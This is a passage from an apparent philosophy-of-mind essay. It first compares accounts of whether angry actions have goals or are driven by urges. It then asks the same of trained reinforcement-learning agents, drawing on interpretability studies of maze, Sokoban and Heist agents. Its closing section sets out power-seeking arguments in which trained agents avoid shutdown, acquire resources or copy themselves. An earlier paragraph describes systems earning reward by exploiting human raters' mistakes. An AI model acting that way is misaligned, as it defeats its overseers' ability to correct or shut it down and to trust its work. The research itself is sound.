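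They do not think that all expressive behaviour is like this. They think people often cover their faces in shame to hide, and kick things in anger to vent. If they are right about venting, some of Wiegman's favourite examples have a goal after all. He would answer that people sometimes want to vent, but we cannot assume that a child who lashes out has that aim. This seems reasonable, though it means we have to judge each case separately and cannot infer from the type of action that it has no goal.

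Wiegman proposes instead that a behaviour is an action if the agent organises it, even if the agent doesn't grasp what it is for. This excludes the pupil's contraction and includes filling in a hostile evaluation, which takes thought and control. He does not fully explain what it is for an agent to organise something, suggesting only that an account should start from what makes a system a subject of psychological states. The fourth premise of his argument is therefore less developed than the others, but it has wide support, since even Smith treats Hursthouse's examples as actions.

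### What an urge is

The state that drives a simple emotion's behaviour is an example of an urge. An urge is a motivational state that meets three conditions:

- A cue sets it off.
- While it lasts, it favours a type of action, and the agent can carry this out in different ways to suit the circumstances.
- No single representation of an outcome both guides the behaviour throughout the episode and would end it when the agent achieved that outcome.

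The third condition allows individual steps to have small goals of their own, such as landing a kick. The definition also doesn't require the agent to feel anything, whereas the "sense of urge" that the psychologist Nico Frijda described includes haste and an expectation of gain.

The table shows how a reflex, a habit, an urge and a goal might each affect what someone does when struggling with a door that sticks.

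| State | What it favours | What normally ends the behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | A fixed movement | The movement runs its course | They jerk back a trapped finger |
| Habit | A learned response to a cue | The response is complete or the cue disappears | They push the door in the way their old one needed |
| Urge | A type of action | The urge subsides, whatever the action has achieved | They kick the door, and perhaps kick it again after it has shut |
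| Goal | Whatever seems likely to bring about the outcome | They register that the outcome has come about | They plane the edge until the door shuts |

Reflexes are easy to distinguish from urges because people have little control over their reflexes, and a reflex cannot take a new form to suit the situation. Habits are closer to urges, since a cue can trigger either and neither depends on the current value of an outcome. But a habit ties a cue to a particular learned response, whereas someone with an urge can find a new way to act on it. For example, an angry person can work out how to use hot sauce as a weapon without having done so before.

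An urge also depends on a passing state. The assistant's mistakes led to harsh evaluations only from participants who were already angry. But a habit may also be stronger in some states than in others, so the ability to find new means is a better sign of an urge. Butterfill's *Two Kinds of Purposive Action* describes a standard contrast between purposive actions, which we explain by the agent's reasons, and responses that we explain by associations. Urges don't fit neatly into either category, because they allow more flexibility than a simple association but don't require the agent to see the behaviour as a means to a further end.

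To tell an urge from a goal, we have to look at what guides the behaviour as a whole and what stops it. The same emotion can lead to either. On Wiegman's account, an angry person can turn an urge into a goal if they recognise what the anger is driving them to do and know from experience what would satisfy it. A participant who realised they were angry about the experimenter's rudeness could leave the assistant alone and ask the experimenter for an apology. They would be doing so because they expected it to resolve the anger, and they could stop once they had the apology.

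## Rival accounts of how emotion moves action

Suppose Nina finds out that her brother has lent her car to a friend without asking. She complains, he tells her she is making a fuss, and she walks out and slams the door. Slamming the door doesn't help her get the car back. On Wiegman's account, Nina has an urge to move against whatever seems to be in her way, and the door happened to be at hand.

Four other accounts explain the slam. They differ mainly over whether Nina represents anything that the slam would achieve, but also over what would stop her from slamming the door again and what would make her behave differently in the next quarrel.

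### Readiness without a plan

Frijda, Ridderinkhof and Rietveld (2014), in *Impulsive action*, try to explain how an unplanned action can have a purpose. They start from appraisal, a fast and largely automatic assessment of what an event means for the things a person cares about. When Nina appraises Tom's remark as a slight, the appraisal puts her in a state of action readiness, which in anger is a readiness to be hostile. This state consists of preparations that stop short of movement, such as a shift of attention and more excitable motor areas in the brain, and is not a representation of how she would like things to be.

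Several actions can suit the same readiness. An angry person can kick, shout insults or turn their back, any of which can hurt or intimidate an opponent. What they do depends on their skills and on what is within reach. A rioter who sees a bicycle, for example, may throw it at a police van. Nina doesn't need an explicit goal, because what she is angry about stays in front of her, or on her mind, until she has finished acting.

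A state of readiness also tends to take over, which Frijda called control precedence. It narrows attention, interrupts other activities and resumes after being interrupted itself. For example, people may keep reproaching someone who has already apologised. Frijda and colleagues also cite a finding that violent marital fights involve more knife stabs than the average knife killing. When people rate a past episode for features like these, their ratings correlate with how intense they say the emotion was.

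Much of the evidence for action readiness comes from what people report. They describe different urges in different emotions, and observers who judge pictures of emotional expressions by what the person seems ready to do agree with each other about as well as observers who name the emotion. These findings show that people feel and recognise readiness to act, but they don't rule out a goal behind it, because someone whose goal was to hurt another person would also feel an urge to do so.

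A critic could object that the account brings goals back in. Frijda and colleagues say that people select an action by what it should accomplish, and that the behaviour tends to continue until it reaches some end state. These are close to Wiegman's two requirements for a goal. Ridderinkhof goes further in *Emotion in Action* (2017). He says that a person has an idea of the effect they want, compares the costs and benefits of the available actions, and predicts what each would do. Any difference between the actual and desired effects then changes how much the person values that action in future.

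Ridderinkhof answers that the motive need not be conscious. We can scratch an itch to get rid of it without having decided to scratch. This defends well the claim that emotional action can be unplanned, but an unconscious representation of a desired effect can still be a goal. His version therefore makes the slam look more goal-directed than the 2014 version does.

On either version, Nina's hostility should subside when her relation to Tom improves, for example if he apologises. Another emotion might also override it. Frijda and colleagues think people often control impulses this way, such as when fear of losing someone's affection holds back anger. They cite a diary study in which 31% of reported emotions were mixed. In the next quarrel, Nina might close the door quietly if she thought in time about how much a slam would upset Tom.

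### A goal that comes with the emotion

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino builds on Frijda's work but gives emotions a goal. In his motivational theory, an emotion is an action tendency with control precedence and a relational goal, meaning a change in the person's relation to something. The goal of anger is to remove an obstacle that the person appraises as blameworthy, and the goal of fear is to avoid something dangerous. Scarantino holds that the person actually pursues this goal, whereas Wiegman's relational aim is only the emotion's function.

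How they pursue it depends on a set of general abilities that Scarantino calls rational control. People use these abilities to decide whether to act on the emotion and what action would suit the situation. Someone whose boss has insulted them might want to retaliate but hold back for the sake of their career. If they do act, rational control turns the plan into movements and adjusts them as the situation changes.

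This differs from ordinary practical reasoning because the person did not choose the goal by deliberating, and because the emotion pushes them to act while they think. The stronger the tendency to act, the less they can control it. Someone who recoils from a suddenly looming object may have no control at all.

Scarantino and Nielsen use the theory to sort Hursthouse's arational actions into several types, alongside more ordinary emotional actions:

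| Type of action | How it relates to the emotion's goal | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Directly instrumental | It helps to achieve the goal | Running from danger, or rumpling someone's hair to be close to them |
| Communicatively instrumental | It helps by influencing someone who sees or hears it | Punching a wall in front of an opponent, or jumping for joy in a way that draws others in |
| Symbolically displaced | It achieves the goal only on a stand-in | Gouging the eyes in a rival's photograph, or rolling in a dead wife's clothes out of love |
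| Radically displaced | It has no instrumental or symbolic connection with the goal | Kicking a door in anger, or adjusting one's tie out of fear before a job talk |

Displaced actions occur when something blocks the original tendency. Scarantino and Nielsen compare them to the behaviour of sticklebacks. A male that meets another male at the border of their territories is motivated both to attack and to flee, and starts digging instead. If a female doesn't respond to his courtship, he fans water through his nest.

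Biologists disagree about what causes displaced actions. One proposal is that surplus motivation "sparks over" into other behaviour. Another is that two conflicting motives inhibit each other and so release a third. A third proposal is that the conflict causes anxiety, which produces the behaviour. Scarantino and Nielsen leave the question to future research, so they can say when a radically displaced action is likely but not why it takes the form it does.

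Nina's slam could belong to more than one type. If Tom is still in the kitchen, the slam may show him how angry she is and make him back down. If he has already left the house, it can't have this effect and is probably radically displaced. Scarantino and Nielsen allow that one action can be both a message and a way of venting.

Their main argument for the theory extends the case of the two widowers. Someone who calmly judges that snow might bring down the roof will gather the family, pick up the coats and choose the best exit. A frightened person with the same belief and the same desire to keep everyone safe may forget the coats, mistake an ordinary crack for a sign of collapse and shout confusing instructions. A tendency that has taken over the person's attention might explain this difference. The argument relies on familiar cases rather than experiments.

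In *The Integrated Theory of Emotional Behavior Follows a Radically Goal-directed Approach*, the psychologist Moors objects that goals like "remove the obstacle" are too abstract to explain much. They leave open why Nina slammed the door instead of arguing with Tom or ignoring him. Scarantino's theory uses rational control to explain this choice, which Moors thinks makes it almost the same as a theory on which the behaviour is goal-directed throughout.

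Scarantino could reply that even an abstract goal rules something out. Nina could deal with Tom's remark by ceasing to care what he thinks, but anger should make her less likely to do this and more likely to confront him. This reply has some force, but it requires us to say in advance what counts as removing an obstacle. Radically displaced actions make that difficult because they don't remove the obstacle, so they seem to fit the theory only if we first assume that something blocked the tendency.

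On this theory, Nina's angry behaviour should end when Tom stops being an obstacle or when the tendency loses its priority. Slamming the door might make Tom back down if he hears it, but not if he has gone. She would be less likely to slam the door next time if she had longer to think or a better way of dealing with him.

### Choosing the slam for its results

Moors borrows the distinction that animal psychologists draw between habits and goal-directed actions. In a stimulus-driven mechanism, a stimulus directly triggers a tendency to act, as when an offence triggers a tendency to attack. The link may be a learned habit or innate. A goal-directed mechanism compares the available actions by how valuable their outcomes would be and how likely each action is to produce them. This comparison can be fast and unconscious. Both mechanisms run at the same time, but Moors thinks the goal-directed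 one usually determines what people do, whether or not the behaviour is emotional.

Nina wants her brother Tom to respect her, and his remark conflicts with this goal. The conflict gives her a further goal of reducing it. She could act on Tom, stop caring about his respect, or reinterpret his remark, perhaps as a sign that he feels guilty. The option with the highest expected utility produces an action tendency, and the result of her action starts the cycle again.

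For an action a with possible outcomes o, we can write the expected utility as

EU(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) V(o)

where P(o | a) is how likely Nina thinks the outcome is if she does a, and V(o) is its value to her. Suppose, with invented figures, that having Tom take her seriously is worth 10. She thinks a calm complaint has a 30% chance of achieving this and a slam a 50% chance, but the slam will also cause bad feeling that costs her 4. The calm complaint is then worth 3 and the slam only 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1.

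Moors suggests that beliefs about emotion can change this comparison. If people in Nina's culture regard anger as irrational and partly excuse what angry people do, the slam will harm her less. If that harm falls from 4 to 1, the slam is worth 4 and she should prefer it. She might even slam harder so that people see her as angry and not just unkind. The wildness of an emotional action could therefore come from its expected results, contrary to what we would naturally assume.

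This account has the advantage of explaining why the same kind of event leads to different actions. People run away from a threatening sound if it comes from a tiger, but towards it if it comes from a train they might miss. The expected results of running explain both cases, whereas a rule linking threat to flight explains only the first.

The experimental support comes from tests, such as outcome devaluation, that change the value of an outcome or people's expectation of getting it. According to a review by Moors and colleagues, behaviour usually changes in the more rigorous tests, which is good evidence that goal-directed control is common. But two of the studies behind this conclusion looked at animals responding for rewards and preschool children making choices, so we can't assume that an angry adult would be equally sensitive to outcomes.

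Addiction is a difficult case for Moors. Some people keep seeking a drug they no longer enjoy, and some relapse too long after quitting for withdrawal symptoms to explain it. Moors replies that the drug may still serve another goal, or that taking it may have become a goal in itself. Either could be true, but Moors could say the same about any action that seems to achieve nothing. To avoid this problem, Moors would need to say which outcomes matter to a person before seeing what they do.

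If Moors is right, Nina will stop her angry behaviour once the conflict with her goal is gone, or when another option looks better. Suppose Tom laughs at the slam, and Nina now thinks slamming has only a 20% chance of making him take her seriously. Even with the smaller deduction, a slam would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1, so she should choose the calm complaint next time.

### Emotions that change the strength of desires

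In *Emotions as Modulators of Desire*, Yip defends the Humean view that a belief and a desire lie behind every action. Emotions still have a distinctive role, because they create desires and strengthen or weaken existing ones. They also directly produce bodily changes, such as tense muscles. The person then acts on the beliefs and desires they have at that moment.

An emotion can strengthen several desires directly, without starting from one general desire that the person must work out how to satisfy. Fear, for example, may directly strengthen the desires to move away from something, to be safe, and to reach for one's phone. Some of these links between emotions and desires may be innate. People acquire others by repeatedly making the same choice in similar situations, or through a single traumatic experience. If Nina often slammed doors in anger as a teenager, anger may now make her want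 to slam them.

This helps the Humean answer the complaint that Smith chose a new desire to fit each case. We can look at a person's history to find out why anger gives them a particular desire. For example, someone with an abusive childhood may want to get away from people who make them angry, even if most people want to confront whoever angers them.

Yip also uses this account to explain the difference between calm and emotional actions. Scarantino imagines two men at a circus when a tiger escapes. Both remember from a documentary that they should move slowly and avoid eye contact. One, who has military training and no fear, walks calmly to the exit. The other stares at the tiger and runs wildly.

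According to Yip, the frightened man's desire to get further from the tiger is stronger than his more abstract desire to be safe. It draws his attention to where the tiger is and makes him run, even though he knows that moving slowly would be safer. The calm man also wants to be safe, but he doesn't have the stronger desire that interferes. This explains the frightened man's behaviour without a separate emotional system, but Yip offers no measurements to show that his desire to get further away is stronger than his desire to be safe.

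A further argument concerns mixed emotions. If someone has just been robbed by a large man, anger may make them want to punch him while fear makes them want to back away. To choose sensibly, they have to recognise that a punch would put them in more danger. Yip argues that this requires a general system in which different desires and beliefs can interact, and that emotions therefore influence action through that system.

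The most serious objection is Wiegman's, that acting on an angry urge does not reliably end the anger. Yip replies that the desire might be to keep doing something, such as destroying things that remind Nina of Tom. Yip also argues that what satisfies a desire can differ from what satisfies the emotion that caused it. Nina's desire to slam the door could end once she slams it, while she stays angry until Tom apologises.

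The second reply is more convincing, because a single angry act can have a goal even if the whole episode of anger does not. The first reply makes the account harder to test, since we can always say that the desire lasted as long as the behaviour did.

On Yip's account, therefore, one slam could be enough, although the remaining anger may give Nina other desires. To change what she does next time, she would have to weaken the link between anger and the desire to slam, or have a stronger conflicting desire.

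### What makes something a desire

Yip's account depends on what desires are. If a desire is only a disposition to bring something about, as Smith's account implies, we may have to attribute desires where there don't seem to be any. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them to be on.

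Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire avoids this result by connecting desire with reinforcement learning. On their view, wanting something for its own sake is having a reward system that treats it as a reward. Getting it can then trigger learning, in which a better-than-expected reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it. In their example, an inexperienced dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile or something it stands for, such as his partner's approval. The man with the radios doesn't want them on if turning them on produces no such signal.

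Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, objects that this account ties desire to received reward. A desire has to motivate someone before they get what they want, but received reward registers only when they get it or afterwards. Pober concludes that desires must be states of expected reward, the counterpart of what the critic estimates in an actor-critic agent.

An experiment with monkeys illustrates the difference in timing. The monkeys received apple juice if they pressed the correct lever after a light blinked. Early in training, their dopamine neurons became more active when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned the task, the neurons became more active when the light blinked instead. The light now made the monkeys expect a reward they hadn't been expecting, while the juice was no better than expected.

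Arpaly and Schroeder considered and rejected this option because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that desires also represent things, so they may have more in common with predictions than this contrast allows. Arpaly and Schroeder could add that they are defining standing desires, which people have even when asleep, and that these don't need to be active before every action. But a theory of desire should explain how a standing desire comes to move someone, and Pober's version has an advantage here.

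Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, allows desires to involve either reward or expected value. This covers desires for things we want only as a means, such as grinding beans to make coffee, which the original theory isn't meant to explain.

The reward theory could also make Yip's explanation of the slam easier to check. If Nina wants the slam for its own sake, an unexpectedly satisfying bang should make her more likely to slam doors in future, whatever Tom does. If she slams the door only to affect Tom, his reaction should matter more than the bang.

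### Where the accounts disagree

The table compares the four accounts of Nina's behaviour.

| Account | What drives the slam | What would end the behaviour | What would change it next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frijda | A readiness to be hostile to Tom, which comes from how she appraised his remark | Her relation to Tom improves, or another emotion overrides the anger | A different appraisal, or a competing concern such as not upsetting him |
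| Scarantino | A prioritised tendency to remove a blameworthy obstacle, possibly blocked and redirected at the door | Tom stops being an obstacle, or the tendency loses its priority | More room for rational control, or a better way of dealing with Tom |
| Moors | The expected results of slamming, compared with those of her other options | The conflict with her goal goes away, or another option looks better | A change in what she expects from a slam or in how much she values it |
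| Yip | A desire to slam the door, which anger has created or strengthened | The slam satisfies the desire, although the anger may remain | A weaker link between anger and this desire, or a stronger competing desire |

An experiment could test how far angry people's behaviour depends on its results. Researchers might have someone provoke participants, then let the participants learn that pressing a button plays an unpleasant noise in that person's headphones. They could then tell the participants that the person has taken the headphones off, and see whether they keep pressing. Moors would expect them to immediately press much less. If anger triggers the pressing directly, they should continue. Frijda and Scarantino could expect something in between, with the angriest participants adjusting least.

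Participants who kept pressing might still want to press the button for its own sake, as Yip's account allows, or might get some relief from pressing it, as Moors could say. The researchers would need to list the relevant outcomes beforehand and change each one separately. In Nina's case, they could fit a door that always closes softly and let her find this out while she is calm. If she wants a loud bang, they would expect her to look for something else to bang the next time she is angry. If anger only triggers the arm movement, they would expect her to push the door as hard as before and walk away.

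Another experiment could distinguish Yip's account from Scarantino's. Researchers could train people to walk out of a game whenever their partner annoys them, until anger alone makes them want to leave. They could then change the rules so that leaving lets their partner win. If anger strengthens whatever desires people have learned to associate with it, the trained participants should still want to leave. If anger gives them the goal of removing the obstacle, they should tend to stay and compete. Training might also produce a habit of walking to the door, so the researchers should block the usual exit and see whether participants look for another.

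Moors also asks supporters of fixed links between appraisals and action tendencies to show that action tendencies vary less within one emotion than between emotions. The test would have to use situations in which people have little reason to control themselves, and rule out that participants were following a cultural script for how angry people behave. A clear positive result would favour Frijda and Scarantino, while wide variation that depended on the results people expected from each action would favour Moors.

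Some of the disagreement is only about how to describe the mechanism. Yip suspects that Scarantino's rational control is the ordinary system of beliefs and desires under another name, and regards Moors's changes in the value of outcomes as equivalent to changes in the strength of desires. If two accounts predict the same behaviour in every test and the same processes in the brain, no experiment can decide between them, and we would have to choose the clearer or more useful description.

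## Whether a trained policy has goals or urges

Researchers can run a trained policy thousands of times, move a single object between runs, and read or alter the numbers inside the network. Rival accounts of human anger are harder to test, partly because researchers cannot replay a quarrel with one thing changed.

Wiegman's model, in which one mechanism triggers an emotion and another drives the behaviour, is about people and other animals. Applying the idea of an urge to trained networks is therefore an inference, and a network need not contain anything like either mechanism. But his two requirements for a goal make sense for networks as well as animals: a representation of an outcome must guide the behaviour, and achieving that outcome must normally end it.

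### How reward could produce urges

The case for urges has three premises:

1. Reward makes actions more likely in the situations where they led to reward. It does not give the policy an outcome to pursue.
2. The part of an agent that chooses actions can depend on different features from the part that estimates reward.
3. When responding to a cue earns as much reward as pursuing an outcome, training does not favour the pursuit.

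The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defends the first premise. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press makes the robot more likely to do the same in similar situations, perhaps through a routine for grabbing any rubbish in the middle of its view. The robot might later learn that pressing the button changes its behaviour. But no press has strengthened a tendency to seek presses, so Turner sees no reason to expect the robot to try to get the button pressed.

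Turner concludes that agents trained this way will probably not pursue reward as their main aim. In 2023 he limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include the one that trained the CoinRun agent. Even within those limits, it counts against only one goal, reward. He expects a capable robot to steer towards a future in which the rubbish is in the bin, and to leave the button alone because pressing it would change what it cares about. Such a robot has a goal, so although Turner's argument supports the first premise, it doesn't show that training produces urges instead of goals.

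One objection is that training should favour policies that seek reward, because it keeps the policies that earn the most. Turner answers that training equally favours policies that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the only red object in a maze is the one that earns reward, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

The first commenter on his essay replied that a system with a good understanding of the world will earn more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, added that the two approaches are equivalent only if reward matches the task perfectly, which is "an extremely strong condition". CoinRun meets this condition, so the objection is weak there. It matters more when people rate a system's work, because a system that predicts their mistakes can earn more reward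 than one that just does the task. Predicting which mistakes people will make in a new case takes more than a fixed response, so imperfect rewards may favour goals over urges.

The CoinRun actor and critic illustrate the second premise, since they learned different proxies. But the actor could have a goal that the critic's estimates don't reflect, so we can't infer from the mismatch whether training gave the actor a goal or an urge.

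Shard theory extends Turner's picture to explain what reward produces. Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a shard as a part of a network that becomes active in certain contexts and steers behaviour. Its example is a baby who gets a lollipop onto his tongue by chance. The sugar sets off reward circuits in the brain, which strengthen whatever computations were active just before. After enough lollipops, the sight of a bright red disc makes the baby reach for it.

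The simplest shards respond to a trigger with a fixed sequence of movements, which makes them more like habits than urges. Larger shards combine many simple ones, and Udell thinks they can become planners. The theory also predicts that simple agents will acquire many proxies at once, because any feature that helps an agent get reward gains some strength. If training instead produced a single proxy, an agent should pursue the same thing in every test.

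Udell acknowledges that the theory does not explain well why people seem to get better with age at learning from mistakes they made long ago. He also says the research programme will probably fail, judging by how such programmes usually fare.

### How reward could produce goals

The third premise is the weakest, because whether it holds depends on the task. Running to the right works in almost every CoinRun level, but a simple response is much less useful when the best move depends on what will happen many moves later.

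In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that had learned the game from 250 million steps of play. The network had no built-in planner or model of the game, though its design let it process each position three times before moving. Earlier researchers had found that such networks play better with extra processing time, which suggests planning but could also result from complicated rules of thumb.

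To count as planning, the agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Bush and colleagues trained probes to read the network's activity at each square and predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted how the agent would next step onto the square. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board position, so the network held information about its future moves that a simple probe could not get from the board alone.

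When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first planned an appealing route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. The network extended plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The researchers could also change what the agent did by altering the plans inside the network.

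This is strong evidence that reward can produce planning even if each update only makes certain actions more likely. The backward search matters most for the question of goals, because in it the agent starts from where a box should end up and works out how to get it there. But the agent did this in levels similar to its training levels, so the study doesn't show what it would pursue after a large distribution shift.

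A later study, *Searching for Goals* (2025), found no such planning in a different agent. The agent was a network with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a game in which the player gathers materials, fights monsters and makes tools. The game has many tasks that depend on one another, so one might expect an agent that plays it well to have goals.

Probes could predict which of several likely goals the agent was pursuing, but probes given only the agent's observations did about as well. The agent's surroundings and inventory often made the best next action obvious. Using the probes' findings to push the network's activity towards another goal did not change what the agent pursued. The study concludes that the agent does not appear to represent explicit goals. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since a network could represent a goal that is also easy to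 infer from its observations. The failed attempt to redirect the agent is better evidence, though another method might have worked.

The same study had more success with the network's parameters. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows, and then transferred the most-changed parameters back to the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters was enough to make the original perform the new task as well as the retrained copy. These parameters might evaluate actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might strengthen an immediate response to cows. The researcher considers the evidence inconclusive and describes the agent as having "goal-conditioned reflexes" without long-range planning.

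The two agents differ in design as well as in their games, so we can't be sure why only one seems to plan. A plausible explanation is that the best move is often obvious from the screen in Craftax, but not in Sokoban. If so, a long and varied task produces goals only if it also penalises agents that merely react to what is in front of them.

### Why orderly preferences do not settle the question

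Another argument for goals is that agents can make consistent choices in situations they never trained for. For each agent, for example, Brown and Young gave every object a single score, and they could usually use these scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. Such orderly preferences may suggest that an agent is pursuing outcomes it values, but they don't prove it.

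But cues that attract an agent with different strengths would produce the same order. Suppose a cross attracts it with strength 2, a ring with strength 1 and a diamond with strength 0, and the probability that it chooses one object over another is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), of the difference in their strengths. It will then choose the cross over the ring 73% of the time, the ring over the diamond 73% of the time, and the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. These choices are consistent, although the agent has no idea what will happen when it reaches any of the objects.

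An agent whose choices seem inconsistent may still have a goal. A person who wants a varied diet may choose an apple after a pear and a pear after an apple, which looks inconsistent only if we ignore what they ate before. To tell goals from urges, we need to know whether an agent's choices change when their consequences change.

### Four tests

Four tests can help distinguish goals from urges. The detour test and the test of a new means examine what guides the behaviour, and the stopping test examines what ends it. Outcome devaluation examines whether the behaviour depends on the current value of its outcome.

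In a detour test, an agent must first move away from the target to reach it. An agent guided by the outcome should do this, while an agent with an urge to move in one direction should get stuck. A fair test in CoinRun would need an agent that had already learned to double back around some obstacles, because ordinary levels run from left to right. Mazes already contain detours. The agent that heads for the top right corner often has to turn left or down to get there, and it can't have memorised the routes because software generates new mazes. This counts against a simple urge to move up and right, but it doesn't rule out an urge to approach the corner combined with skill at finding routes.

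Devaluation needs more care, because a policy whose parameters no longer change cannot learn that an outcome has become worthless. In CoinRun, researchers could start the agent next to the end wall and train it with no reward for touching the wall. They could then put it back at the start of a level and stop further learning. An agent that had been running to reach the wall should now run less. But the extra training might also weaken its general tendency to run right, since the same parameters control its behaviour everywhere. To check for this, researchers could train the agent from the beginning on two kinds of level that end in walls of different colours, and devalue only one colour. This follows Adams and Dickinson, who gave their rats two foods and made only one unpleasant.

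The closest result comes from Heist, a game in which an agent collects up to three keys to open locks before it can reach a gem. It always needs the blue key first, then the green, then the red. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, reports a test in which the researchers removed the locks, making the keys useless, and put each key and the gem in a separate arm of a cross-shaped maze. The agent still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

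The agent evidently did not choose the key for what it would open. This resembles the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted, but the rats had learned that the food made them ill, whereas nothing had taught the agent that a key is useless without a lock. A second difference is that the agent might have acquired the goal of collecting the blue key for its own sake. The result is evidence that the agent was not planning to reach the gem as directly as possible, but it does not show whether the key is a goal or a cue.

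Another test is to give the agent an unfamiliar way to reach the same outcome. For example, a CoinRun level could have a lift just to the left of the start that carries the agent to the far right. An agent that wants to be at the end and knows how lifts work should take it, while an agent with an urge to run right should ignore it. Researchers would first have to teach the agent about lifts in levels where they lead somewhere else. Otherwise, it might ignore the lift only because it doesn't understand how lifts work. The Sokoban agent's longer route around a blockage is a mild version of this test, because the agent found another way to the target but still used a familiar means, pushing boxes.

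Langosco and colleagues effectively ran a stopping test on CoinRun when they made the end wall permeable. The agent didn't stop at the wall, but it could still have had the open-ended goal of getting as far right as possible. The lift would distinguish this goal from an urge to move right, because an agent that wanted to be further right should be willing to step left to take the lift.

Researchers could extend the corner maze beyond its old top right corner and see whether the agent stops there or keeps going. A failure to stop would be weaker evidence than it is in animals, because training episodes usually end when the agent reaches the reward, so it has had no practice at stopping.

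| Test | Prediction if the agent has a goal | Prediction if it has an urge | Closest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | It moves away from the target when the route requires this | It keeps trying to move in the favoured direction | The maze agent reaches the corner by winding routes |
| Devaluation | It stops pursuing an outcome that has become worthless | It continues while the cue is there | The Heist agent takes the blue key first without any locks |
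| New means | It uses an unfamiliar method that it knows will work | It keeps to the favoured type of action | The Sokoban agent replaces a blocked route |
| Stopping | It stops once the outcome has come about | It continues until the urge subsides | The CoinRun agent runs through the end wall |

No agent in the table has a result for all four tests. The results support attributing an urge to the CoinRun agent more strongly than to the maze agent, whose route-finding is hard to explain by a favoured direction alone.

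### Redirecting a maze agent from inside

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese was always in the top right five-by-five region of the maze. In new mazes, the agent sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes to the top right corner, and occasionally to neither.

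In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated, always guessing that the agent would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using three distances: from the junction to the cheese in steps, from the junction to the cheese in a straight line, and from the corner to the cheese in a straight line.

The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped to predict the agent's choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. An agent comparing the lengths of two routes should go by the number of steps, because cheese on the other side of a wall may be close in a straight line but a long walk away. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. An urge would work this way, although an agent with a goal might also use straight-line distance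 as a rough estimate of how far it has to go.

Inside the network, the researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the layout of the maze. The researchers replaced the activity of the 11 channels with their activity from another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the junction in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the information they carry about where the cheese is.

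The researchers then set one of the 32,768 numbers in this layer to a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The method worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better than changing one. Moving the real cheese worked better than either, so other parts of the network must track the cheese too.

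Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. They meet part of Wiegman's first requirement, since they help determine where the agent goes and the agent finds its own way there. But an urge to approach something also requires a representation of where that thing is, just as a moth has to register a lamp's position to fly towards it. Researchers could test whether the edited number also sets a stopping point by leaving the edit in place after the agent reaches an empty square and seeing whether the agent stays there.

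In the Heist agent, strongly negative activity marked the parts of the maze that it still had to visit, and faded around each object once the agent had collected it. This hints at a goal, which we would expect to last until the agent gets something and then disappear. The activity could also have faded just because the object was no longer on the screen. Removing an object before the agent collects it would be a useful check.

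The Heist researchers could redirect their agent too, by adding the same number to every activation in one layer. With the right number, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time and still navigated competently. This suggests that the network chooses a target and finds a route by partly separate processes. The researchers warn that such edits may push the network into states that never occur in normal play, so the results may not show how it usually chooses.

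### Why it matters for power-seeking

Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous depend on AI systems having goals. Ngo and colleagues expect systems with the wrong goals to acquire resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown, because these actions help with almost any goal. An agent has to reason from ends to means to recognise that they help.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider the set of all goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training, which for CoinRun includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They explicitly assume that the agent learns one of these goals at random, that the goal works like a reward function, and that the agent acts optimally for it. The agent then enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can reach from there occurred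 in training, so the training reward does not constrain how much the agent values them.

Suppose that, under one such goal, shutting down is worth 5 and staying in some other state is worth 0.4 per step. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, staying there forever is worth 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, so the agent shuts down. Under a second goal with the two values swapped, shutting down is worth 0.4 and staying forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so the agent avoids shutdown. Both goals fit the training data equally well because neither state occurred in it.

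If the agent gives enough weight to the future and could keep returning to any of n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. At most one goal in n + 1 then favours shutdown, so with nine such states, a randomly chosen goal has at most a 10% chance of favouring it.

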